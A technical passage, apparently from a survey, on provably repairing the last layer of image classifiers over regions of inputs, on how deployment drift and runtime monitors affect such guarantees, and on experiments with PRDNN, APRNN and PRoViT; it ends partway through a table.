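In the toy example, adding 1 to both biases of the extractor makes it linear on the region. The features there become (1 + x, 1 − x), neither ReLU switches off, and the L becomes a straight segment from (2, 0) to (0, 2). However, this also changes the features of many other images, so it is no longer a last-layer repair. APRNN can leave the extractor unchanged only if it is already linear on the region.

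APRNN and other methods that list a region's corners can handle only regions with few enough corners to list. A polytope spanned by seven photographs has at most seven, however many pixels the photographs have. But a region in which each of n pixels varies independently has 2^n corners, which is too many to list for full-size images.

### Bounding the features with a box

A third approach replaces the feature set with an over-approximation. Verification tools already compute these. The simplest is a box, which has a lower and an upper limit for each feature. The tool starts with limits on the pixels and carries them through the network layer by layer. For a weighted sum, it sets each input to the limit that makes the sum largest, then to the limit that makes it smallest. For a ReLU, it replaces negative limits with zero. In the toy example, the inputs to both ReLUs range from −1 to 1, so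 each feature ranges from 0 to 1 and the box is the unit square.

A last layer that is correct on the whole box is also correct on the feature set inside it. A box in p features has up to 2^p corners, or about 10^231 for the 768 features of ViT-B/16, but a linear program can cover the box without listing them.

In what follows, m is the centre of the box and r is the list of its half-widths. Every point in the box is v = m + e, where each entry e_i lies between −r_i and r_i. The score difference at that point is

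c · m + d + (c_1 e_1 + … + c_p e_p)

The entries of e vary independently, so each term reaches its minimum separately. If c_i is positive, the worst case is e_i = −r_i, and if c_i is negative, it is e_i = r_i. In both cases the term equals −|c_i| r_i. The last layer is therefore correct on the whole box exactly when

c · m + d − |c| · r ≥ margin

where |c| is the list of absolute values. When r is zero, this is the ordinary constraint for a single image.

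As with the l1 norm, the program can replace each feature's absolute value |c_i| in the condition with an extra variable a_i, constrained by a_i ≥ c_i and a_i ≥ −c_i. Since r_i is never negative, a larger a_i only makes the condition harder to meet, so any solution also satisfies the original condition. Setting a_i equal to |c_i| shows that the encoding excludes no valid weights. The a_i depend only on the two classes, so all regions with the same label can share them. For one label in a 1,000-class ViT-B/16, this adds 767,232 variables, about as many as the layer has weights.

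PREPARED, Tao and Thakur's method from *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, encodes a linear layer with fixed input limits in essentially this way. For a weight w and a feature between lo and hi, it adds a variable V with V ≤ w · lo and V ≤ w · hi. The largest possible V is the smallest value the product of weight and feature can take. Summing these variables and the bias gives the lowest score of a class, and reversing the inequalities gives the highest. Tao and Thakur prove that these score limits are exact.

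PREPARED then compares the scores' separate limits, requiring the lowest score of the correct class to exceed the highest score of every other class. This is stricter than the condition above, because it subtracts (|w_l| + |w_j|) · r instead of |w_l − w_j| · r. If two classes both put a weight of 5 on a feature with half-width 1, that feature adds the same amount to both scores, so it cannot change which is higher. Using separate limits still subtracts 10 from the margin. The program may therefore reject a correct last layer or make a larger edit than necessary. Bounding the score difference directly avoids this.

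PREPARED can also edit the last k layers together. It uses a verification tool to bound the features that enter the first of these layers, and it can change all of that layer's weights and biases. The inputs to the later layers depend on this edit, so changing their weights too would multiply one unknown by another. PREPARED therefore keeps those weights fixed and changes only the biases. For each ReLU between the edited layers, it encodes the upper limit exactly but uses a looser lower limit, which is a fixed fraction of the lower limit on the ReLU's input. When k = 1, there are no such ReLUs, and all of the last layer's weights and biases can change.

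### When a box is too loose

We now add a second image to the toy specification. It has pixels x = 0 and y = 0.9 and should get the label "mailbox". Its feature vector is (0.9, 0.9), which lies outside the triangle but inside the unit square.

A last layer whose "sign" score minus "mailbox" score is 1.4 − v1 − v2 can separate this image from the triangle. On the triangle, v1 + v2 is at most 1, so the difference is at least 0.4. At the mailbox image, the difference is −0.4. The layer therefore labels both the whole triangle and the mailbox image correctly, with a margin of at least 0.4.

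No repair is possible with the box, because any last layer that labels the whole square "sign" also labels (0.9, 0.9) "sign". For the weights above, the box condition gives 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, which is the score difference at the corner (1, 1). No image in the region has features near that corner, since x and −x cannot both be 1. A solver would correctly report that the program has no solution, and an engineer could wrongly conclude that the last layer has no repair. When a program built from bounds is infeasible, the bounds may just be too loose, whereas infeasibility with exact vertices proves that the last layer cannot meet the specification.

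One remedy is to split the input region. In the toy example, splitting the region by the sign of x shrinks each box to one arm of the L, which makes the repair possible. Splitting works well along a line, but the number of parts grows quickly when many pixels vary.

### Keeping track of how features move together

Tighter bounds record some of the dependence between features. A zonotope is a region of the form

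v = m + e_1 g_1 + … + e_q g_q

where m is the centre, each e_k lies between −1 and 1, and each g_k is a fixed vector called a generator. One e_k can move several features at once. The same derivation as for the box gives the condition

c · m + d − (|c · g_1| + … + |c · g_q|) ≥ margin

Each c · g_k is linear in the unknown weights, so extra variables can again represent the absolute values. A box is the special case in which every generator changes only one feature.

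For the toy region, a standard zonotope bound for ReLUs has centre (0.25, 0.25) and generators (0.5, −0.5), (0.25, 0) and (0, 0.25). With the score difference 1.4 − v1 − v2, the condition gives 0.9 − (0 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.4. The zonotope has a larger area than the square (1.25 versus 1) and includes impossible negative features, but it allows the repair that the square ruled out because it excludes the corner near the mailbox image.

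Linear relaxations bound each feature by linear functions of the input instead of constants. On the toy region, max(x, 0) lies between 0 and (1 + x)/2, and max(−x, 0) lies between 0 and (1 − x)/2. The two upper bounds sum to 1 for every x, so the resulting over-approximation is exactly the triangle.

| Region of features | Area | Lowest value of 1.4 − v1 − v2 | Contains the mailbox image? |
|---|---|---|---|
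| Exact convex hull | 0.5 | 0.4 | No |
| Linear relaxation | 0.5 | 0.4 | No |
| Zonotope | 1.25 | 0.4 | No |
| Box | 1 | −0.6 | Yes |

A linear relaxation is harder to put into the repair program, because the region is a general polytope described by inequalities. The program must ensure that the smallest value of c · v + d over this polytope is large enough, while c and d are themselves unknown. ProF, the method in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, solves this with linear programming duality. Write the polytope's inequalities as A p ≤ D, where p lists the features and the inputs, and extend c with zeros for the inputs. Suppose that some non-negative multipliers λ satisfy Aᵀλ = −c. Then for every point in the polytope,

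c · p = −λ · (A p) ≥ −λ · D

so the multipliers prove a lower limit on c · p. The duality theorem states that the best multipliers reach the true minimum, so nothing is lost. The repair program can therefore include λ as extra unknowns and require d − λ · D ≥ margin. A and D are constants, so every constraint is linear.

ProF uses two multipliers per feature and two per input. If every input number of a ViT-B/16 can vary, ProF needs 302,592 multipliers for each region and rival class. If the region is a line of images between a clear photograph and a foggy one, the position on the line can serve as the only input, which reduces the count to 1,538.

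Looser bounds also lead to larger edits when a repair exists. ProF's running example has two features and an output of 1 − 0.1h1 − 0.1h2, which must not be negative anywhere in the region. The box allows both features to reach 14 at once, though no input achieves this. Under the l1 norm, the smallest repair changes the weights by a total of 0.129 for the box, 0.098 for the linear relaxation and 0.075 for the exact feature set. ProF first trains the feature extractor to shrink the boxes, so only its proof step is a last-layer repair.

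Vision transformers contain curved operations, such as the softmax in self-attention, so they have no finite set of linear pieces to enumerate. Region repair has to bound their features instead, as Tao and Thakur do for BERT, a text transformer.

Outside vision, *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repairs a network that certifies the safety of a controller. It covers a region with a finite grid of points and assumes a limit on how fast the functions involved can change. Under that limit, a large enough margin at every grid point rules out violations between the points. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this approach does not suit regions in which many pixels vary.

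### How hard region repair is

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, classifies the general repair problem. Given a network, a polytope of inputs, linear conditions on the output and a limit on how many parameters may change, the problem is to decide whether some permitted edit makes every input in the polytope satisfy the conditions. Verification, which is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, only involves deciding whether a property holds for all inputs with the parameters fixed. Repair also involves deciding whether there are parameters that make the property hold.

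Wurm proves two upper bounds on the difficulty of repair. If the edited parameters can take only finitely many values, the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, the class of questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every response?". If they can be any real numbers, it is in ∃∀ℝ, the corresponding class for polynomial conditions on real numbers. Real-valued parameters make the problem nonlinear because they multiply the values that pass through the network. Wurm conjectures that repair is among the hardest problems in each class. Repair is at least as hard as verification, because verification is the special case in which no parameters may change.

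Last-layer repair of a ReLU network is easier than the general problem if any number of last-layer weights may change. If no repair exists, some subset of the key points already has contradictory constraints. This subset needs at most one more point than there are editable parameters. Given these points, a linear program can confirm the contradiction, so the problem is in co-NP, as is verification.

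Repairing the last layer over a whole region is no easier than verification, however. Suppose an extractor outputs a single feature, and we want to know whether the feature stays below a value t throughout a region. If one test image reaches t, the answer is no. Otherwise, we label the region "sign" and add a "mailbox" image whose feature is exactly t. An extra pixel that is zero throughout the region can supply such an image. A last layer can separate the two if and only if the feature never reaches t in the region. A fast method for deciding whether a last-layer repair exists would therefore also be a fast verifier. The hard part is finding the vertices of the feature hull. Once they are known, solving for the weights takes time polynomial in their number.

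## What a last-layer guarantee covers when the feature extractor is frozen

A last-layer repair is computed from stored feature vectors, so its guarantee about images is conditional. The deployed system labels a repair image correctly if it computes the same feature vector for that image as the engineer's system did, and computes the class scores accurately enough that the correct class still scores highest.

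For the features to match, the deployed system needs

- the same extractor weights,
- the same preparation of the image, from decoding the file to resizing, cropping and rescaling the colours,
- the same numerical precision, and
- hardware and software whose rounding errors are either the same or too small to matter.

Nawas and colleagues state their guarantee for the network as a mathematical function, so these conditions remain implicit.

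### What changes the features

Updating the extractor does the most damage to the guarantee. If a new version computes the same features but lists them in a different order, the repaired weights multiply the wrong numbers, and no margin protects against that. After any update, the engineer has to recompute the feature vectors and solve the optimization problem again.

Image preparation is easier to overlook. Different software libraries decode the same JPEG file into slightly different pixel values and resize images by different rules. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of such mismatches, compares ImageNet accuracy under the training setup with accuracy after one step has changed. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for a convolutional network and two vision transformers.

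| Change at deployment | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | Swin-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image decoder (average) | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Resizing method (average) | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Resizing method (worst) | 1.69 | 0.74 | 1.27 |
| Colour conversion | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 16-bit numbers | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 8-bit integers | 0.06 | 1.12 | 0.55 |
| All combined | 3.95 | 2.89 | 3.59 |

The combined figure for ResNet-50 also includes a change to a pooling layer.

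These losses understate the number of labels that change, because new errors and lucky corrections cancel out. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, compared labels one by one after converting trained models for use on phones and servers. None of the 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit precision changed any labels. Quantised models store numbers as 8-bit integers, and four quantised versions of ResNet-50 and the vision transformer DeiT changed between 2.4% and 4.1% of the labels, although their accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the original. One of them corrected 102 errors and introduced 114. Two quantised copies of the same ResNet-50 that differed only in the 256 images used for calibration disagreed on 3.4% of the test images.

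In these four versions, the labels that changed were mostly on images where the top two classes had been close. For DeiT, 84% of the changes fell in the tenth of the images with the smallest gap between the two highest probabilities. Repaired images are likely to have a small gap too, because minimizing the size of the edit doesn't favor margins larger than the required one. In all four of *WARP*'s experiments on text transformers, the smallest margin among the repaired examples was 1.000, exactly the required minimum.

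Rounding also depends on the order of operations. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order on each run. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier can be sound for the exact network and still be wrong about the deployed one. Its demonstrations use networks built to misbehave at a particular precision or order of addition, so they do not show how often ordinary networks are affected. In Rane's tests on ordinary networks, changing the batch size, number of processor threads or type of processor changed no labels, as long as the precision stayed at 32 bits. However, one converter lowers the precision of matrix multiplications by default, and this alone changed nine of 7,854 labels for a small network.

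### How much drift a margin absorbs

Suppose the deployed extractor outputs v + e where the engineer's system output v. Let c be the weight vector of the correct class minus that of another class. The score difference between the two classes then changes by c · e. If each feature i changes by at most r_i, the score difference changes by at most |c| · r, which is the amount that region repair subtracts for a box of features. The label stays correct if, at v, the correct class's score exceeded every other class's score by more than the value of |c| · r for that class.

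In the earlier worked example, the repair that edits classes 1 and 2 leaves the image at (2, 1) with c = (−0.725, 1.275) and a margin of 0.1. The absolute values in c add up to 2, so the label stays the same if each feature drifts by less than 0.05, but the two classes tie at (2.05, 0.95).

A large margin does not by itself protect against drift. Doubling every weight and bias in the last layer doubles all the margins, but it also doubles |c| · r, so the layer tolerates no more drift than before. An engineer who expects drift should therefore require a margin of m + |c| · r instead of m. The program stays linear and needs the same extra variables for the absolute values as region repair.

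An engineer can check a pointwise repair more simply by running the complete deployed system, starting from the image files, on every image in the repair set. If any label is wrong, the engineer can collect the feature vectors from the deployed system and solve the program again. Using the deployed system's features from the start avoids the problem. The check has to use the exact copy that goes into service, since two quantised copies can disagree. It is conclusive only if the system gives the same output on every run, so an allowance for drift is still useful on hardware where the output varies.

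Rane shows that such a check can be small. It used the 200 training images with the smallest margins, chosen before any conversion. The check flagged all 40 converted vision models that changed at least 0.5% of labels, and it flagged none of the conversions that changed no labels.

Re-running images cannot confirm a region repair, so the program itself must allow for drift. If r bounds the drift for every image in the region, requiring m + |c| · r at every vertex of the feature polytope covers the whole polytope.

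### Listed images, nearby features and nearby images

Three claims about a repaired classifier sound similar:

- It is correct on the listed images.
- It is correct in a ball of features, meaning on every feature vector within some distance of a listed image's own.
- It is correct in a ball of images, meaning on every image whose pixels are within some distance of a listed image's pixels.

If a last-layer repair meets the first claim with a positive margin, the correct classification automatically holds for every feature vector inside a ball around the original one. The distance from the original feature vector to the decision boundary between the correct class and a rival is their score difference divided by the length of c. The ball's exact radius is the smallest such distance over all rivals. For the image at (2, 1), it is 0.1 / 1.467, or about 0.068. The ball doesn't provide a guarantee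 about pixels, because a small change in the image may move the features a long way.

*WARP* provides a certificate of this kind. The method edits the second-to-last layer, so a nonlinear step and the final layer come after the edited weights, and the distance to the boundary is no longer a simple formula. The certificate uses a Lipschitz constant instead, which is a limit on how many times larger a change in the output can be than the change in the input that caused it. The certified radius is

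margin / (2L)

where L is the product of the greatest stretching factors of the two layers' weight matrices. The accompanying proof assumes that the margin changes at most L times as fast as the input. The correct limit is √2 times L, but dividing by 2 more than makes up for the difference, so the radius is still valid.

The radius is measured around the repaired layer's input, a list of 768 numbers. On SST-2, a sentence-sentiment dataset, the mean radius was 0.222 for the text transformer DistilBERT and 0.020 for the larger BERT. *WARP* attributes the gap to the larger weight changes that BERT needed. But before the main repair step, BERT's layer already had a stretching factor of 13.4, compared with 2.2 for DistilBERT. That difference alone would make BERT's radius about six times smaller.

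To see how conservative these radii are, the researchers drew 1,000 random changes per example from balls of growing size and recorded the size at which the label first flipped. No label flipped within the certified radius. The median first flip came at 25 times the certified radius for DistilBERT and 250 to 400 times for BERT, although about a third of the DistilBERT examples on SST-2 had flipped by 20 times the radius.

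However, random draws exaggerate the safety, because in 768 dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to the most harmful one. Even if the decision boundary were flat and lay at the certified radius, 1,000 random draws would typically first cross it at eight or nine times that radius. The certificate therefore understates the safe radius, but probably by much less than the multiples of 25 to 400 suggest.

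The certified balls also contained few, if any, of the attacks the repair was meant to resist. Of 1,207 adversarial sentences (reworded to fool the classifier), only five had features within 20 radii of a repaired example, and the median distance was 36.9 radii. The repaired DistilBERT still classified 68.7% of the sentences correctly, but the certificate does not explain this accuracy.

### From a feature radius to an image radius

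Extending a guarantee from a ball of features to a ball of images requires a limit on how fast the extractor's output can change. Suppose that for every image within distance R of a given image, the distance between their features is at most K times the distance between the images. If the last layer is correct for all features within ρ of the given image's features, then the whole classifier is correct for all images within ρ / K or R of the given image, whichever is smaller. The radius can't exceed R because K may need to be larger farther away.

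The simplest way to get K is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the individual layers. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with controlled constants, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) warn that this usually gives a very pessimistic result. The product assumes that every layer stretches the change as much as it can, but a layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. For a network on MNIST digits, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) gives a simple global bound of 236, with which a margin of 10 certifies an image radius of only 0.03. Bounds computed separately around each image made the certified radius 6.14 times larger on average. The alternative is to carry a whole region of images through the extractor and bound the features directly, as region repair does.

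Vision transformers pose a further problem because their standard attention step has no global Lipschitz constant, as *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves. For example, suppose there are three tokens, each a single number: 0, s and −s. Attention replaces each token with a weighted average of all three, with weights that depend on the products of the tokens. The token at 0 has a product of zero with every token, so it weights all three equally and its output is 0. If that token moves slightly above zero, its weights shift towards s and away from −s, and its output grows (1 + 2s²) / 3 times as fast as the token itself. This rate is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. Since s can be arbitrarily large, the rate has no upper limit.

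If the tokens have a maximum size, there is a finite Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, lists several such local bounds, which grow with token size and sequence length. Real images have limited pixel values, so a vision transformer has a finite constant on them, but it is difficult to compute one small enough to give a useful image radius.

Another option is to build the extractor so that K is 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) does this for ImageNet models with one to two billion parameters, using layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. It leaves out attention because attention's Lipschitz constant is hard to control. If the last layer of such a model were repaired, a guarantee that holds within some radius of an image's features would also hold within the same radius of the image itself. But the extractor has to be designed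 this way from the start, so this option does not help an engineer who has to repair an existing vision transformer.

Even an image radius guarantees only that the label stays the same. Brau and colleagues stress that a confidently wrong prediction can also be certified. In a repair, the engineer supplies the correct label for the central image and must assume it is right for every other image in the ball. That assumption is reasonable for invisible changes but less so for larger ones.

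### Images that share a feature vector

No last-layer repair can separate two images with identical feature vectors. In vision transformers, very different images can have almost the same features, at least when someone searches for such cases. In *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) adjusted a photograph's pixels step by step until its features nearly matched those of an unrelated photograph. The altered photograph looked the same as the original to a human viewer. A classifier built on these features labelled altered pictures of cats as a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda and a zebra. Their main test used a 630-million-parameter image model, and they report similar results for BEiT, DeiT and Swin, three other families of vision transformers.

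The number of pixels helps explain why such images exist. The main model turns 150,528 pixel values into 1,024 features. Near any image, the features depend almost linearly on the pixels, so there are at least 149,504 independent directions in which a small change barely affects them. The features are extremely sensitive in other directions. Salman and colleagues found that the features changed about 100 times faster along directions chosen by their search than along random ones, which is another reason to distrust random stress tests.

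*Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) reports weaker matches for medical images altered to imitate the features of images showing a different condition. On two datasets of eye photographs, the cosine similarity with the imitated image's features was 0.84 and 0.77, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. These vectors are still more than 30 degrees apart, so a last layer could separate them. Both studies constructed their collisions, and neither measured how often unaltered photographs collide.

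When two images that need different labels have nearly identical feature vectors, a repair may exist but be fragile. If the vectors are a distance δ apart, the decision boundary must pass between them, so at least one lies within δ/2 of it. If both images need a margin of m, the weight vectors of the two classes must differ by at least 2m/δ, which is 200 for m = 0.1 and δ = 0.001. Such weights may satisfy the linear program, and the repair may pass every check on the engineer's computer, but a slight shift in the features after quantisation could undo it.

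Collisions also mean that a larger ball of features is not always better. If the last layer labels a whole ball "street sign", it gives that label to every image whose features fall inside the ball, including an altered picture of a mailbox.

### Checking features while the system runs

When bounds on the extractor are too loose to be useful, an engineer can assume limits on the features and check the assumption on each new image. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues applied this assume-guarantee approach to an Audi network that takes camera images and outputs the next point a car should drive to. They recorded the neuron values in a layer near the output on training images and built a polytope around those values. They then verified only the layers after that layer, for every vector in the polytope. While the car drives,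 a monitor raises a warning whenever the neuron values leave the polytope.

They preferred this to computing bounds from all possible pixel values. Such bounds include images that no camera would record on a road, such as images without any texture, and the verifier kept returning these as counterexamples.

In a last-layer repair, the engineer would require the correct label throughout a polytope of features and have the monitor check whether each new feature vector lies inside it. If the polytope is a box, the check takes 1,536 comparisons per image for the 768 features of ViT-B/16, which is negligible next to running the extractor. Because the monitor reads the features that the deployed system produced, the proof no longer depends on identical resizing, precision or hardware before the last layer. The engineer knows from the proof, before deployment, which label every image that passes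 the monitor will get, whereas running the last layer gives the label of only one image at a time.

A box that spans the smallest and largest value of each feature over n images can raise false alarms. A new image from the same source falls outside the range of a given feature with probability 2/(n + 1). An average ImageNet class has about 1,281 training images, so if 768 features varied independently, a box built from one class would reject about 70% of new images of that class. Real features are correlated, which changes the figure, but a box built from a few hundred repair images would still be likely to reject many ordinary ones. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), which describes an early monitor, calls every alarm genuine in the sense that the pattern did not occur in training, but the classifier's label may still be correct.

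Widening the box reduces alarms but requires the last layer to be correct on more feature vectors, so the linear program may have no solution. Cheng and colleagues found that boxes were often too coarse for a proof even without widening. In some cases, they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons, which excludes corners of the box far from any training image's features.

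They proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right, but they could not prove that it never suggests driving straight ahead then. Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a condition on pixels, so they used a second small network to recognise it from the same neurons. If that network misses a right-hand bend with probability γ, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ.

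Engineers still use box monitors because they are fast and leave the model unchanged. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes one for a system that detects runways during landing, and combines it with separate checks on whether the system was designed for the current conditions and whether the image resembles the training data.

These extra checks matter because a box of features does not correspond to a compact group of similar pictures. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) shows that, for fully connected ReLU networks, the inputs that pass a box monitor form a union of polytopes, one for each linear region that meets the box. Some of these polytopes may contain images that look nothing like those used to build the box. An altered cat picture whose features fall in the dog box would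 pass the monitor, and the last layer would label it "dog", as the proof guarantees.

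## Experiments on finite image sets: the model and repair-set sizes reached

Nearly all the evidence on provable repair of ImageNet models comes from one research group at the University of California, Davis. Sotoudeh and Thakur published PRDNN in 2021, Tao and colleagues APRNN in 2023, and Nawas and colleagues PRoViT in 2024. Only the PRoViT experiments are strictly last-layer repairs.

The table lists the largest repairs from each study. The PRoViT rows are for its linear program without fine-tuning. The "Photographs" column gives the number of different photographs behind each repair set, because some sets contain many altered versions of the same photograph. Drawdown and generalisation are in percentage points.

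| Tool | Model | Parameters | Layer edited | Images | Photographs | Time | Drawdown | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN | SqueezeNet, 9 classes | 0.73 million | Best of 10 | 752 | 752 | 508 s | 5.3 | Not measured |
| APRNN | ResNet152 | 60.2 million | Convolution in last block | 50 natural | 50 | 2,935 s | 1.33 | Not measured |
| APRNN | ResNet152 | 60.2 million | Convolution in last block | 50 foggy | 50 | 2,666 s | 1.32 | 19.0 |
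| APRNN | VGG19 | 143.7 million | Fully connected, near the end | 50 natural | 50 | 3,671 s | 0.72 | Not measured |
| APRNN | VGG19 | 143.7 million | Fully connected, near the end | 50 foggy | 50 | 1,918 s | 0.02 | 23.0 |
| Standard program | ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | Last | 700 | 70 | 28,115 s | 0.03 | 12.0 |
| PRoViT | ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | Last | 2,000 | 200 | 1,423 s | 0.12 | 11.7 |
| PRoViT | ViT-L/32 | 306.5 million | Last | 10,000 | 100 | 3,095 s | 0.02 | 31.7 |
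| PRoViT | DeiT | Not given | Last | 10,000 | 100 | 2,576 s | 0.05 | 31.5 |
| PRoViT | ViT-L/32 | 306.5 million | Last | 2,000 | 2,000 | 151,557 s | 0.12 | 5.4 |

### PRDNN: 752 photographs on a small network

Sotoudeh and Thakur reduced SqueezeNet to nine output classes. The reduced network classified 93.6% of ordinary validation images correctly, but only 18.6% of the natural adversarial photographs from the same nine classes. The repair sets contained 100, 200, 400 or all 752 of these photographs.

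For each repair set, they tried ten layers one at a time and reported the layer with the lowest drawdown. That drawdown was 3.6, 1.1, 5.1 and 5.3 points, from the smallest set to the largest. The largest repair took eight and a half minutes without a GPU, counting only the best layer. Trying all ten layers in sequence, as an engineer would to find the best one, took over four hours, and three of the ten gave no repair.

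These drawdown figures are rough. The test set had only about 500 images, so 5.3 points is about 26 images, and the fall from 3.6 to 1.1 when the repair set doubled is probably noise. The same images were also used to choose the best layer, which makes the result look slightly better than it would on new images. Sotoudeh and Thakur did not measure generalisation because the adversarial photographs share no feature that a repair could carry over to new pictures.

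In this experiment, computing how each class score changes with each weight took much of the time, because PyTorch had no fast routine for it. A last-layer repair avoids this slow step, since the gradient of a class score with respect to that class's weights is the feature vector.

### APRNN: large convolutional networks, 50 images

Tao and colleagues moved to full-size networks with all 1,000 classes. Each repair set had 50 images that the network misclassified, either natural adversarial photographs or validation images with medium fog. They edited a convolutional layer inside the feature extractor of ResNet152 and a fully connected layer near the end of VGG19, an older convolutional network.

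Every repair succeeded and took between 32 and 61 minutes. PRDNN ran out of memory on both networks, on a machine with 384 GB. Drawdown, this time measured on all 50,000 validation images, was at most 1.33 points.

The generalisation figures come from an easy test. Tao and colleagues used the same 50 photographs with the other four levels of fog, which makes 200 images, so the 19 points for ResNet152 are 38 images. Fixing a picture in medium fog often fixed the same picture in thin or thick fog, but we can't tell from this test whether the repair helps with foggy pictures of anything else.

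The drawdown of the two natural adversarial repairs is also uncertain by a factor of more than two. The paper reports 1.33 points for ResNet152 and 0.72 for VGG19, whereas Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) show 3.15 and 1.86 in *APRNN*, the code release that accompanies the paper. They warn that the solver can return a different repair on each run, but this can't fully explain the difference, because the instructions show the same higher figures for the stored networks from the original experiments. The sample output uses different section numbers from the paper, so it may belong to an earlier draft.

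### PRoViT against the standard program

Nawas and colleagues compared the standard linear program with their reduced one on ViT-B/16. They picked classes at random and took five photographs from each. Each photograph appeared with two corruptions (brightness and fog) at five severity levels, which gave 50 images per class.

With 100 images from two classes, the standard program took 1,580 seconds and the reduced program took 17 seconds. With 700 images from 14 classes, the standard program took nearly eight hours and the reduced program took 261 seconds. On larger sets, the standard program ran out of memory, while the reduced program still ran with up to 2,000 images from 40 classes.

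When both programs finished, their repairs differed by less than 0.01 points in drawdown and less than 0.2 points in generalisation, so leaving the other classes' weights unchanged barely affected the quality of the repair.

To test the standard program on larger repair sets, Nawas and colleagues cut ViT-L/32 and DeiT down to 50 classes. The standard program could then handle 2,000 images, and the reduced program was two to nine times faster. Quality was again similar, except on a DeiT repair of 1,200 images, where the standard program lost 8.00 points of ordinary accuracy and the reduced program lost 0.92. The standard program is allowed to edit every class, so its smallest edit can't be larger than the reduced program's, yet it lost almost nine times as much accuracy. This is a real case of the problem in the worked example, where a smaller edit was no safer for other images.

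### What 10,000 images amount to

The largest repair sets were for ViT-L/32 and DeiT with all 1,000 classes. They again used five photographs per class, but each now appeared with four kinds of weather corruption (fog, brightness, frost and snow), at five severities and five angles of rotation between −10 and 10 degrees. That makes 100 versions of each photograph and 500 images per class. Twenty classes give 10,000 images, all made from 100 photographs.

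Repairing such a set is harder than repairing 100 images and probably much easier than repairing 10,000 unrelated ones. If all versions of a photograph had nearly the same features, the program would in effect be separating 100 points. That is far fewer than 1,025, the number of affinely independent points that a last layer on ViT-L/32 can fit with any labels. But the corruptions and rotations do change the features. Before the repair, ViT-L/32 got only 16–21% of the repair images right, compared with 77% of clean validation images.

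Nawas and colleagues also repaired sets with up to 400 classes and five foggy photographs per class, each in a single version. The largest of these sets has 2,000 different photographs, more than any other repair set and almost twice the number that ViT-L/32's last layer is sure to fit. It is therefore better evidence that the frozen features separate the classes than the set with the most images, although it has only a fifth as many images.

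The generalisation test was much stricter than APRNN's. It used the other 45 validation photographs of each repaired class, with the same corruptions and rotations, so a gain means the repair helped on photographs that weren't used in it. For the 10,000-image repairs, accuracy on this test rose by about 32 percentage points. Nawas and colleagues don't give the starting accuracy. If it was close to the starting accuracy on the repair set, the repaired models still misclassified about half of the test images.

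A drawdown of 0.02 points on 50,000 images is a net loss of ten correct answers. This is very small, but the test set makes it look a little smaller than it is. ImageNet-C consists of altered validation images, so the validation set contains the clean originals of all 100 repaired photographs. If ViT-L/32 originally misclassified 23 of these originals, in line with its average error rate, and the repair corrected them too, those gains would offset a loss of about 0.05 points elsewhere. The true drawdown on unrelated images could then be several times the reported figure, though still under a tenth of a point.

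Drawdown was also low with 400 classes edited (40% of the total), at 0.12 points for ViT-L/32 and −0.01 for DeiT, so editing few classes does not fully explain it. A solver can satisfy the constraints against the unedited classes by raising the biases of all the repaired ones, which risks drawdown, but there is no sign in these figures that it relied on doing so.

### How the run-time grows

Repairing ViT-L/32 on 2,000 images took 440 seconds when the images came from four classes and 151,557 seconds (42 hours) when they came from 400. The table shows the reduced program's time on this model.

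| Classes in the repair set | Images | Total time | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,000 | 440 s | 0.22 s |
| 20 (model cut to 50 classes) | 2,000 | 468 s | 0.23 s |
| 20 | 10,000 | 3,095 s | 0.31 s |
| 100 | 500 | 3,287 s | 6.6 s |
| 200 | 1,000 | 30,094 s | 30 s |
| 400 | 2,000 | 151,557 s | 76 s |

Up to 20 classes, repair time depends mainly on the number of images. Going from 4 to 20 classes at 2,000 images added only 28 seconds, although the sets are not fully comparable because the second had no rotated images. Most of the time on these small programs probably goes into work done once per image, such as building its constraints.

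With 100 classes or more, the number of classes has the largest effect on repair time. The 400-class repair has 20 times as many variables as the 10,000-image repair (410,000 against 20,500) and four times as many constraints. It took 49 times as long, even though Nawas and colleagues ran it on a larger machine with 1.5 TB of memory. They used only five images per class because of memory limits.

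The reduced program therefore suits a narrow problem, such as recognizing street signs and traffic lights in bad weather, but is a poor fit for a model that performs poorly on every class in fog. No published experiment goes beyond 400 of the 1,000 classes.

The size of the feature extractor matters much less, since it affects the program only through the length of the feature vector. ViT-L/32 has 3.5 times as many parameters as ViT-B/16 but only a third more features, so the parameter counts in the first table are a weak measure of how difficult a last-layer repair was.

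### Linear program, fine-tuning or both

The three PRoViT variants differ in how they affect images outside the repair set and in how long the repair takes. The figures below are for ViT-L/32.

| Repair set | Variant | Drawdown | Generalisation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
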